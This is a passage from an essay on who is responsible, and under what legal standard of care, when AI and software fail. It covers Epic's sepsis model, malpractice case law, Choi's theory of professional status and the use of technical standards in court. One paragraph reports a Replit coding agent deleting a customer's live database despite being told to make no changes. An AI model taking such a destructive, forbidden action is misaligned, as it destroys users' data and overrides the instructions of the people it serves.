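Three years later, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported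 an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

They then counted alerts at a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, which raises the question of who was supposed to do what.

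| Stage | Who decided, for the 2018 model | What they could have known | Where a record should exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and settings | Epic | Which methods had worked on similar problems | Epic's training code |
| Data | Epic, using records made by hospital staff | How staff came to record sepsis and order drugs | Epic's definitions of inputs and outcomes |
| Testing | Epic before release, then any hospital that chose to repeat the test | How scores compared with actual cases | Test reports by Epic and the hospital |
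| Integration | The hospital | Who would receive alerts and how busy they were | Minutes of whoever approved the system |
| Threshold | The hospital, with advice from Epic | How many cases and false alarms each setting would produce | The setting and its date, though perhaps not the reason for it |
| Monitoring | Mainly the hospital | Whether alerts still matched diagnoses | Stored scores and patient records |

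### Epic's decisions

Developers choose an algorithm and its settings before training starts. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) examines this work to decide which standard of care should govern it, and finds that developers have less freedom in these choices than outsiders might expect. PyTorch, a popular toolkit, offers 21 built-in ways to measure a model's error during training, but developers usually pick from the few that have worked before on the same kind of problem. They settle many of the remaining choices by trial and error. Epic chose a standard statistical method that adds up the patient's measurements with a fixed weight for each, which was unsophisticated but probably not negligent.

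The training data deserve more suspicion, and Choi sorts their faults into three kinds. Data can be incorrect, for example because people labelled them wrongly. They can be insufficient, like the photograph collections that left facial recognition worse at identifying darker faces. And they can be illegitimate, because someone took them without consent or because they record past injustice, as arrest records may. Developers often reuse datasets or pay low-skilled workers to label them, so the person who made a mistake may work for a company that the developer has never dealt with.

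Two of Epic's choices about data look like mistakes. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the first version of its sepsis model may have performed poorly partly because it was compared with non-clinical labels, and partly because it used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A score that rises after the order gives her little new information, but in a test on old records it counts as a correct prediction. Any ward doctor could have explained this to Epic.

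Testing could have caught the problem. Developers normally hold back 20% to 50% of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure its errors on the part they held back. Choi notes that this predicts future performance only if the held-back data resemble the real world. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of Epic's model at different hospitals, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not predict from a single figure supplied by the developer where in that range its own results would fall.

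The person who runs the test also chooses what to count. In the 2026 study of Epic's second version, between 13% and 26% of the hospital stays that the model flagged involved sepsis. When the researchers instead counted every high score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was between 2% and 4%. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who saw only the first might be surprised by the number of alarms.

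Such tests can be poorly documented. Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees for the company's own results on the second version.

### The hospital's decisions

Integration means fitting a model into a workplace. A hospital decides whether an alert pages a nurse or only appears on a screen, and whether to silence repeated alerts about the same patient. The Therac-25 is relevant here because it was deadly with code that had been safe in an earlier machine. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of the software, and that engineers should record the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident.

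The hospital also sets the threshold, the score at which an alert goes out. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold at which the second version would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four American health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more of its cases.

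Even the right threshold misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Of every 1,000 stays in the Michigan data, about 41 involved sepsis. A threshold of 14 would catch 25 of them and also flag 17% of the other 959 stays, or about 163, so the staff would get about 188 alerts to find 25 cases. A lower threshold would find more cases but produce more false alarms, and staff who get too many false alarms learn to ignore alerts. Someone at the hospital has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each case caught, and that judgment is more medical and ethical than technical.

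Monitoring is the stage most easily left without anyone responsible for it. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients. A hospital could have run this test using only records it already kept and compared the resulting AUC with Epic's.

Epic should therefore answer for the choice of data and for the performance it reported, and a hospital should answer for relying on that report without checking it. A hospital had a better excuse in 2018 than after the Michigan figures became public in June 2021.

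### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a different algorithm and a clinical definition of sepsis. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals can adjust the new version using their own past records, whereas the first version had fixed weights.

Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 visits to the four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This is a large improvement, but Epic changed the algorithm, the data and the tuning together, so the study cannot show which change helped most. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic recommends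 ignoring scores for such patients.

Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

Local adjustment has made the system more accurate, but it has also moved part of the work on data and testing from the developer to the deployer, which makes responsibility for a failure harder to trace. If the tuned model fails, an investigator will need to know whose records the hospital used, who ran the tuning and who approved the result.

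### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning systems create a worse problem than dividing responsibility among many people. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and could control it. Nobody writes the rules that a learning machine follows, and the rules may change while it is in use, so its maker and its operator cannot fully predict it. Matthias thought it would therefore be unfair to hold either of them responsible for everything it does. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

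The first Epic model hardly fits this description, since its weights were fixed and anyone with the records could have tested it in advance. The loan-scoring model fits much better, since it retrained itself every month and no one chose which applications it refused in March.

Critics reply that responsibility does not require predicting each particular outcome. Someone who releases a tiger in a park cannot know whom it will bite, but she knows enough to be at fault. Likewise, the software company and the bank knew that a new version would go into service each month without review, and they could have added a check. Matthias is probably right that nobody is to blame for the March refusals as a prejudiced loan officer would be, but someone may still be to blame for running the system unchecked.

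Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that the technology does not make a responsibility gap inevitable. Whether one appears depends on the rules and practices people adopt, including whether they allow companies to sell machines for which no one will answer. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He pointed out that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a penalty, and that when one fails the others may still work.

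Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They separated the problem of having no one to blame from three others: people who cannot explain a decision to those it affects, officials who cannot account for it to the public, and engineers who do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm. They proposed narrowing all four by designing systems, and the organisations around them, so that at least one person understands both the system and her own responsibility for it. The bank could do something close to this by naming one analyst to check each new version.

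These replies do not settle cases in which everyone may have behaved well. For example, a developer might test a pedestrian detector thoroughly, a regulator might accept a miss rate of one in ten thousand, and the deployer might monitor the detector properly, yet it could still miss someone. Strict liability could still make a company compensate the person's family, as the owner of a circus tiger must pay for injuries even if she locked the cage. But compensation does not assign blame, and John Danaher warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people may go on looking for a culprit who does not exist. The family could reasonably expect the company to explain what happened as well as compensate them.

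The remaining gap is much smaller than the one Matthias described. It also exists without machine learning, since a patient can die even when the surgeon was careful.

### General-purpose models

A hospital that uses a general-purpose text generator to summarise patients' notes takes no part in the first stages in the table. The laboratory that trained the model chose the algorithm and the data, probably without considering the hospital. The hospital writes some instructions, connects the model to its records and starts using it. If it retrains the model slightly, it still inherits most of the earlier choices, as Choi observes.

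The laboratory could not have known about every use, and the hospital cannot inspect the training data. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the creator of such a model may share the blame if it did not make the model's purpose clear. That gives the laboratory a reason to publish limits on use, but it could also use a long list of warnings to shift the blame for every harm onto customers. Only the hospital can test the summaries against its own patients' notes. It should also record which version of the model produced each summary, because the laboratory may replace the model without any decision by the hospital.

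### Code written by AI

Until recently, it was clear that a person had written each line of conventional software. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build the most capable models. In January 2026, Anthropic told *Fortune* that the share across the company was between 70% and 90%.

Such figures measure code, not decisions. An engineer may still choose what to build, reject two attempts and approve the third. But an investigator who asks why a program handles an unusual case badly may find that no human considered it, whereas the Therac-25's programmer could at least have explained what he was trying to do.

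The obvious person to hold responsible is whoever approves the code, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, have adopted this rule. Their guidance on AI assistants requires a human to review the code she submits, take full responsibility for it and sign it, and forbids AI agents to add the signature. This meets the test for assigning responsibility because it identifies a person, gives her a duty and lets the project's maintainers reject her work if she neglects it.

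The rule works less well as the amount of code to review grows. An engineer who used to read 200 lines of a colleague's code a day might now receive 5,000 lines from an agent, and her signature on all of it will mean less. The Software Engineering Code allows her to approve software only if she has good reason to think it is safe. If her manager's schedule leaves no time to read the code and she signs anyway, the manager should share the responsibility.

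Agents that act as well as write code can do harm before anyone reviews their work. In July 2025 a coding agent supplied by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes. The customer had chosen to use the agent, and a laboratory had trained its underlying model, but Replit had decided that the agent could access live data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. Like a hardware interlock, this separation works whatever the software does, and if it is missing, it is easy to find out who left it out.

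## Why courts do not treat software developers as professionals

Identifying the engineer who made a bad decision leaves open how careful she had to be. American law judges doctors and lawyers by the customs of their own profession and nearly everyone else by reasonable care. Courts have almost always held software developers to reasonable care. The choice of standard affects whether a jury can find a practice negligent even if the whole industry follows it, who can recover money, and whether a code of ethics matters in court.

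### The customary care rule

Suppose one surgeon in five still closes a certain wound by an older method, and a patient's wound reopens. If the law held surgeons to reasonable care, as it does home inspectors, a jury could find that every surgeon who uses the older method is careless. Under the customary care rule, the surgeon has traditionally won if the profession still accepts the method.

Choi's *AI Malpractice* describes the rules that support using professional custom as the standard of care. The claimant normally needs an expert witness to establish the custom, unless anybody could recognise the mistake. The custom can include a minority school of thought that most practitioners reject. In many states, a member of the profession must also certify that the case has merit before a court will hear it.

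Professional status also increases legal risk. Kaner (1996), in *Computer Malpractice*, lists several advantages for a client who sues a professional. Courts refuse to enforce contract terms that limit damages for malpractice. The client may have longer to sue, may be able to avoid an arbitration clause, and has a better chance of winning punitive damages. Kaner, a lawyer who also works on software testing, adds that he risks a malpractice claim if he gives a stranger foolish advice at a cocktail party.

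Judges who refused computer malpractice claims have generally assumed that professionals owe a higher standard of care. Choi calls this a misconception, because a profession's customs may demand more than a jury would in some respects and less in others. Both views are partly right, since professional status often makes carelessness harder to prove but increases what the defendant must pay once it is proven.

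### The computer malpractice cases

In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), an NCR salesman studied a company's business and advised it to buy an NCR computer, which never performed several of the promised functions. A federal court in New Jersey held NCR liable for breach of contract but rejected the idea of computer malpractice in a footnote. It saw no reason to impose greater liability on an activity just because it was "technically complex and important to the business community", and declined to create a new kind of claim without precedent. Later courts have often quoted the footnote.

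Twenty years later, in *Heidtman Steel Products v. Compuware*, a steel company complained that Compuware had delivered a computer system that did not work. A federal judge in Ohio, applying Michigan law, found that no Michigan court had treated computer consultants as professionals. Michigan courts had also refused to treat nurses, morticians and newspaper publishers as professionals. The judge quoted an 1879 decision about estate agents, which reasoned that anyone could take up or drop that business whenever they liked. Anyone can do the same with programming. The judge also dismissed the ordinary negligence claim, because the steel company had a contract and had lost only money.

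A few courts went the other way.

| Case | Malpractice claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatlos v. NCR (1979) | Refused | No precedent, and complexity is not enough |
| Invacare v. Sperry (1984) | Refused, but ordinary negligence allowed | Computer staff owe the same care as other skilled trades |
| Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil (1986) | Allowed | The firm claimed skills that it knew it lacked |
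| Diversified Graphics v. Groves (1989) | Allowed | The consultants had superior knowledge and fell short of professional standards |
| Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital (1992) | Refused | No licence and no binding code |
| Heidtman v. Compuware (1999) | Refused | No Michigan precedent |
| Bridgestone/Firestone v. Cap Gemini (2002) | Allowed | Tennessee law covers skilled trades as well as professions |
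| Superior Edge v. Monsanto (2014) | Refused | Missouri generally limits such claims to licensed occupations |

*Diversified Graphics* is the best-known exception because a federal appeals court decided it. Diversified hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it choose a computer system, sued over the result, and won. On appeal, the firm argued that Diversified had never defined the professional standard the firm was accused of breaking. The court found that standard in the firm's own practice guidelines, which incorporated consulting standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

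Lawyers disagree about what this case established. The judge in *Superior Edge* treated it as a case about accountants, who were already professionals under Missouri law. Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, thinks the judge misread it, because the appeals court relied on the firm's expertise in computer systems and looked for the standard of care of a "computer systems consultant". The text of the decision supports Tobey. But the court found a written standard only because accountants had one, and a firm of programmers would probably have had nothing comparable.

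In an update of his article from 2000, Kaner counted between one and five successful computer malpractice lawsuits in American history, depending on what qualified. He thought only the 1986 Indiana case was unambiguous. His count is based on published decisions, so it leaves out settled claims. Choi's column in Communications of the ACM exaggerates slightly in saying that every court had refused to recognise software developers as professionals, but the exceptions are few and none started a trend. The *Superior Edge* judge found that the "overwhelming majority" of courts had refused such claims. In late 2025, Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* still listed the lack of formal licensing as one of the main obstacles.

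Nearly all the plaintiffs in these cases were business customers with contracts, and some, like Chatlos, recovered money under the contract. The cases therefore did not decide what a developer owes to someone with no contract. According to Musser, courts have let claims proceed when software in a physical product injured someone, as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. But he describes developers as close to immune from liability for financial harm. The general bar on negligence claims for purely financial loss stops most lawsuits, and software licences disclaim most of the remaining liability.

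### Choi's test for a profession

The courts' list of traits describes the people who do a job. In *Software as a Profession*, Choi (2020) proposed looking at the work instead. He argued that the law should treat an occupation as a profession when its work needs subjective judgment because the science is uncertain, carries a high risk of bad outcomes even in competent hands, and serves a vital social function.

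Juries are most likely to be unfair under these conditions. Some patients die and some defendants go to prison even when they have good doctors and lawyers. Jurors who see only the death or the conviction will easily find something the doctor or lawyer could have done differently. If that were enough to win a lawsuit, fewer doctors and lawyers would take the hardest cases.

Choi gives examples of occupations that fail the test. Barbers rarely injure anyone. Electricians can start fires, but they agree about how to prevent them, so a jury can fairly judge whether an electrician followed the safety rules. Keeping tigers is dangerous and uncertain, but society can manage without it. The test also fits the history better than the list of traits does. Courts began to apply the malpractice rule to doctors when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves. More recently,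 some courts have stopped deferring to architects and engineers because, Choi argues, the conditions that justified deference have faded.

Software development needs judgment, he argues, because nobody can test a large program completely. The number of routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions in it. A program with 60 independent yes-or-no branches has 2⁶⁰ possible routes, about 1.15 billion billion, and checking them all at a million tests a second would take more than 36,000 years. Developers therefore have to choose what to test, and every large program ships with undiscovered errors.

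Technical standards do not give courts a clear measure of careful software development. Choi examined the standards for safety-critical software, where firms have the most money and the strongest incentives to make software safe. The leading standard, IEC 61508, sorts systems into four levels of rigour, but its drafters concluded that they could not quantify the risk of software failure. Another standard, ISO/IEC 9126, lists qualities that often conflict, such as reliability and efficiency. Backup components, for example, make a system more reliable but less efficient.

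Choi also describes the app that the Iowa Democratic Party used to report its 2020 caucus results. A small, inexperienced team built it in under two months without independent testing, and on caucus night it crashed and misreported votes. The developers replied that the app was simple and their effort was proportionate. Under a customary care standard, other developers would testify about whether competent teams release such an app without independent testing. This seems more informative than asking jurors, who already know that the app failed, to decide whether the developers were careful enough.

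Choi's argument is strongest for aircraft, hospital and banking software. It is weaker for mobile games, which are not essential and rarely hurt anyone. He would let courts decide case by case who belongs to the profession, as they have done for dentists and nurse practitioners, but the boundary would be much harder to draw in an occupation without licensing.

### Why AI modelling may be different

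Choi reached a more doubtful conclusion about machine learning in *AI Malpractice*. Because much of a model's behavior comes from its training data, its developers make fewer choices than conventional programmers do, and a court has fewer decisions to examine. Tests on a sample are also more informative about untested cases, because a trained model approximates a pattern in the data and nearby inputs usually produce similar outputs. In conventional software, a failure can lie on any single path through the code. Choi therefore expected experts to agree about more of the work as the science matured.

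In 2024 he still thought the first two conditions leaned towards professional status. Modellers chose many settings by trial and error, and some harmful results were unavoidable even when they did the work well. But he did not think AI was vital, because most AI services improved something that already existed, and communities often banned those the public objected to. He added that prominent people in the field had called for a pause and warned of human extinction, which made it odd to let the field set its own standards.

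He recommended strict liability for the time being, modelled on the law of early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute classified flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity because pilots could not control aeroplanes as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious damage, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Manufacturers and operators paid for crash damage. Courts dropped the rule as flying became safe and common.

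To see the effect of each standard, suppose that Epic's first sepsis model failed to flag a patient, the doctors relied on it, and the patient suffered lasting harm.

| Standard | What the patient would have to prove about Epic | When Choi would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The model caused the injury | Now, while AI is not essential |
| Customary care | Competent developers would not have built or tested a model this way | Later, for decisions on which experts disagree |
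| Reasonable care | A careful developer would have built or tested the model differently | Later, for decisions on which experts agree |

Epic's use of antibiotics as an input probably belongs in the last row, because any ward doctor could have pointed out the mistake. How to balance missed cases against false alarms belongs in the middle row, because competent people disagree about it.

### What has changed since 2024

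Choi wrote that the question of which standard to apply would return when AI became "an ordinary fixture of everyday society". AI has since become one, and this is the change since 2024 that matters most to Choi's argument. People use AI daily at work, at school and for medical questions. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's second sepsis model, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

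Whether AI is essential is a separate question, and the answer depends on the use. A town that loses its only doctor has no substitute, but if a hospital switched off its sepsis model, nurses would still check on patients. A company that has replaced its junior programmers with coding agents would find it much harder to do without the agents. It therefore makes little sense for a court to decide the question once for AI as a whole.

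The prediction that experts would converge has been less accurate. They now agree about some mistakes, such as the choice of inputs in the first sepsis model. But Choi was mostly describing models that classify things, and he acknowledged that checking a generative model's output was harder and more expensive. A text generator can give many acceptable answers to one question, and a small change in wording can turn a good answer into a bad one. An agent also needs conventional software around it to control which files and databases it can reach. After Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, the company fixed a fault in this surrounding software. The distinction Choi drew between software development and AI modelling is therefore less clear than it was in 2024.

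He also thought that a small community of specialists might agree more easily on good practice. He cited 2019 estimates of between 22,000 and 300,000 AI specialists. Many of the people who now make important decisions about AI systems, such as hospital employees who write instructions for a text generator, have never trained a model.

The stage of strict liability has not begun. Musser treats AI as a kind of software, and the law he describes in late 2025 protects developers more than ordinary defendants. The American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, and its recommendations may influence judges. But if courts now decide that AI is too common for strict liability, they will have skipped the period in which, on Choi's argument, developers were supposed to pay for the harm they caused.

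### Criticism of the theory

The law scholar Rebecca Crootof reviewed *AI Malpractice* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, in September 2024. She agreed that strict liability was the better rule in the near term, but she worried about what would follow it. Her example was OpenAI, which had published an account in March 2023 of how people might misuse its models and how it had tried to prevent this. Under a reasonable care standard, a jury could decide that the company had foreseen the harm and done too little about it. Under a customary care standard, OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had done more than most similar companies, and it would not be liable if that argument succeeded.

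The most serious difficulty with Choi's theory seems to be that customs in a young industry may be only what companies did in a hurry the year before. Customary care works reasonably well in medicine because doctors had developed their customs over generations. Choi's conditions also grant deference to an occupation when its work is still unpredictable and society has come to depend on it, which is when people are least able to protect themselves. Letting juries override outdated customs, as the 2024 restatement does in medical cases, would be a partial remedy. Musser likewise regards custom as only a presumption, which juries can set aside in exceptional cases.

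Crootof also pointed out that Choi's test depends on words such as "substantial", "serious" and "essential", which have no fixed meaning. Negligence law uses many such words, but juries usually apply them to one case at a time. By contrast, a judge chooses the standard of care, and that choice becomes a precedent that may be hard to overturn after the technology has changed. The history of architects and engineers suggests that courts can reverse themselves, but slowly.

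She asked whether courts had to choose one standard for everything a developer does. They do not choose a single standard in healthcare, where a pharmacist who misreads a prescription faces the ordinary standard. Choi's own long-term plan allows for a mixture of standards. A mixture is probably the most workable form of the theory, although the parties would then argue in every case about whether experts really disagreed.

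Musser objects that Choi adopted the professional standard of care without the limits that come with it. For financial losses, professionals owe duties only to their clients and to a few others whom they expect to rely on the work. Musser would keep this limit, partly because an error in a program is repeated in every copy. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 caused roughly $10 billion in losses, which would bankrupt almost any company that had to pay them all. But with the loan-scoring model, the limit would let the bank sue the software company and leave the 23-year-old who was refused a loan with no malpractice claim, because she was never the software company's client.

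He also notes that malpractice claims usually target individuals, while most developers work for large companies. Choi thinks firms could adapt, but Musser is deeply sceptical, because insurers struggle to cover even large companies against a failure that affects every customer at once. It is also unclear whether an occupation as varied as software development has customs that a court could identify.

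Tobey, a lawyer who also trained as a doctor, predicts that courts will extend professional duties to the people who build software that takes over diagnosis. He reasons that patients need the same protection whoever makes the diagnosis, and that the programmer may be the nearest human to the decision. Kaner had made a similar point about companies whose programs claim to give medical or legal advice, since the law already allows malpractice claims against people who give such advice without a licence. He had not yet seen a lawsuit of this kind against a software company.

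Tobey also thought software development was acquiring the traits of a profession, but part of his evidence was the licensing examination for software engineers, which its organisers have since abandoned.

### The consequence for codes of ethics

If developers are not professionals, a court can treat the ACM Code as evidence of what careful people do, but the jury can ignore it. In his Communications of the ACM column, Choi writes that codes have "little bite" for such occupations, because a defendant whom the jury finds careless cannot escape liability by showing that she behaved ethically. In a recognised profession, evidence of customary practice is decisive, and a code can help shape that practice. The computing societies wrote codes partly to win professional recognition, but Choi thinks the courts have to recognise the profession before the codes can matter.

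In *Diversified Graphics*, the court used a professional body's standards for accountants to decide whether the firm had to pay. If courts recognised software engineers as professionals, a claimant could cite the Software Engineering Code in the same way against an engineer who approved a program without good reason to think it safe.

But Choi also requires a code to reflect and guide what members of the profession actually do. Kaner doubted that the Software Engineering Code did. He had never seen anyone quote it in a business setting, and he observed that companies routinely shipped products with hundreds or thousands of known defects, despite the code's clause on approving software. Under customary care, the engineer's lawyer could call witnesses to testify that everyone ships products this way, and the jury might have to accept it. Professional status would then give legal force to the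 industry's habits, and to the code only where engineers already followed it.

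## Reasonable care and the use of technical standards in court

American courts have mostly refused to judge software developers by professional custom, so anyone who sues a developer for negligence has to prove a lack of reasonable care. In a case about a model, Choi expects the reasonably careful developer to know every technique in common use but not the latest research, whether the defendant is a paid expert or a hobbyist. Someone who cleans training data might be compared with an ordinary high-school or college graduate. These comparisons help a jury decide what the defendant should have known, but not how much testing was enough.

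### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner should have kept someone aboard a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that looks for disease on chest scans, and the hospitals will use it on 10,000 patients over 85. The model has a fault that will injure one in 500 of these patients, at an average cost of $50,000 per injury. The expected loss is therefore 20 injuries, or $1 million. Testing the model on this age group would cost $200,000 and lead the company to fix the fault. This burden is a fifth of the expected loss, so reasonable care requires the test. It would still require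 the test to prevent five injuries ($250,000), but not to prevent three ($150,000).

The result depends on the size of the group. If the hospitals had only 1,000 patients over 85, the same fault would injure two of them at a cost of $100,000, and the company could skip the test, although each patient would be in as much danger as before. Many jurors would probably object, and they are usually free to, because American judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful party would have done and do not give them the formula.

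A more serious problem is that the company may not know P. A model's error rate on one group of people may reveal little about its errors on another, especially if the training data includes few people from the second group. Suppose the company has scans from only 200 patients over 85, and the model made no harmful mistakes on them. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of harmful mistakes could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. The model might therefore injure anywhere from none to 150 of the 10,000 patients, for an expected loss between nothing and $7.5 million. The two sides' experts could each choose a defensible value for P and reach opposite conclusions. If the company had no scans from anyone over 85, the experts would have no basis for choosing any value.

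Ignorance should not excuse the company, because that would give companies a reason not to look for problems. A court could instead consider a precaution whose burden is easier to estimate, such as warning hospitals not to use the model on patients over 85 until someone has tested it on that age group. The company would lose some sales by giving this warning. Similarly, under the ACM Code, nobody should deploy a system whose risks they cannot predict unless they keep reassessing those risks.

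### The T.J. Hooper

The company might reply that its competitors do not run the test either. Hand had dealt with this defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after barges sank in a storm while under tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the weather reports. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and the owners argued that they had followed the custom of the trade. Hand held them negligent. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and that some precautions are so necessary that it is careless to leave them out even if everyone else does.

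Custom deserves some respect because people in a trade learn from accidents. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that a new custom in a new field reflects little such experience, so a court has less reason to trust it. An AI company that relies on other companies' recent practice is therefore in a weaker position than the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

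Custom can still help a claimant. If two competitors test their models on older patients, a jury will more readily believe that the test is affordable, just as the radios on some tugs showed that other tugs could have carried them. But a company would probably not lose a case for omitting a test that a university laboratory had described a month earlier.

### How courts have used technical standards

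Hurwitz and Lu studied how much weight American courts give to written industry standards, which may seem a better guide than custom because a committee has set down what people in the field should do. They searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions that discussed industry standards and liability, and kept the 107 in which the discussion mattered. They found that following a standard is almost never conclusive, and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable.

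In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), the court treated an electrical safety code and the power company's own internal standards only as evidence of due care. It gave greater weight to the company's breach of a condition in a federal permit, because the permit had legal force.

The survey has limits, which Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge. The sample is too small for statistical analysis and leaves out unreported cases, and many of the decisions concern ladders, vehicles and industrial machines rather than software. Hurwitz and Lu also used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft the analysis, which they then revised. Some errors remain, including a footnote that appears to merge two cases, so a lawyer should check each case before relying on it. The main finding is still probably sound, because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and the American Law Institute's Restatements.

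Hurwitz and Lu used the decisions to identify seven questions that courts tend to ask about a standard. The last column applies them to the company that sells the scan model.

| Question | A decision in the survey | The scan model |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim is it? | *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023): in Pennsylvania, a manufacturer may not use compliance to defend a product's design in a strict liability claim | The company could cite a standard in a negligence claim, but not in a strict liability claim like this one |
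| What is the standard meant to prove? | *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008): a later standard could show that a safer design had been possible | A newer testing guide could show that the test on older patients was possible |
| Who wrote it, and how? | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022): the drafting process supported trust in ISO standards | A guide by several organisations would carry more weight than the company's own |
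| Does it apply to this defendant and this risk? | *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005): workplace rules for employers were irrelevant to a manufacturer | Rules on operating the model may concern the hospital and not the company |
| When did it appear? | *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002): a 1975 standard did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974 | A 2023 standard proves little about a sale in 2021 |
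| Is the dispute really about an expert's method? | *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018): the court rejected an expert's opinion on warnings because he cited a standard without applying it | The patient's expert must identify the step that the company skipped |
| Does a statute give it more force? | *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021): Texas law presumed that a car meeting federal standards was safe, but the claimants overcame the presumption | The answer depends on the state |

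Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often the two sides argued about whether jurors should hear about a standard at all. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works* (2003), an Ohio court excluded a standard on hammer use because jurors might have thought it bound the man using the hammer. Courts had a similar worry about X-ray images in the 1890s, when doctors warned that jurors would trust the images too much. Judges admitted the images but required an expert to explain them, and Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to treat AI standards similarly.

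### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Two documents are especially likely to appear in cases about AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and privacy. Choi observes that NIST leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges that experts lack agreed ways to measure these qualities. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it identifies risks, records decisions and follows up incidents. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers the organisation's procedures and not any particular model. The scan company could therefore hold one without having tested its model on patients over 85.

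Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, thinks many lawmakers are mistaken to treat NIST's documents as a ready-made standard of care, because a standard makes practice uniform and NIST's recent frameworks tolerate almost any practice. He attributes this permissiveness to an earlier failure. In 1965 Congress told the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform federal standards for data processing. Over the next ten years it spent nearly four-fifths of its budget for this work on standards and guidelines, but published only 27 standards, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards and codes for states and counties. It published 97 more in the following decade, including some on encryption and programming languages, and the government has since withdrawn nearly all of them. When presidents turned to NIST again, starting in 2013, it wrote voluntary frameworks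 without concrete measures.

Choi concludes that there may be no single reasonable way to develop software, and that if the federal government's experts on standards gave up looking for one, lawmakers should not expect them to supply it now. Choi also concludes that a legislature that makes a NIST framework the test of reasonable care is in effect letting each company govern itself.

The history supports him only in part. In the first ten years, government auditors issued a dozen reports finding that the agency lacked the money and staff for the task, so its slow progress does not prove that the task was impossible. A few of its encryption standards are still in force and used around the world, which suggests that NIST can write precise rules when engineers agree on what to measure. Engineers may eventually agree on how to test a model that reads scans, but probably not on how to test one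 that answers any question a user types.

Fryc takes nearly the opposite view in *Incentives or Obligations?*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. He argues that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are becoming legal requirements in practice, and that following them can be decisive in most strict liability cases. His evidence is that courts admit industry standards and often call them highly probative. This is consistent with Hurwitz and Lu's findings, but evidence can be highly probative without being decisive, and in Pennsylvania the jury in a strict liability claim over design would not hear about the company's compliance.

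The frameworks may well help claimants more than defendants. They set no threshold, so a company cannot use them to prove that it tested enough, but a claimant can use them to show that the company skipped a whole step, such as recording whom it tested the model on or setting up a procedure for complaints from hospitals.

### A code of ethics as evidence

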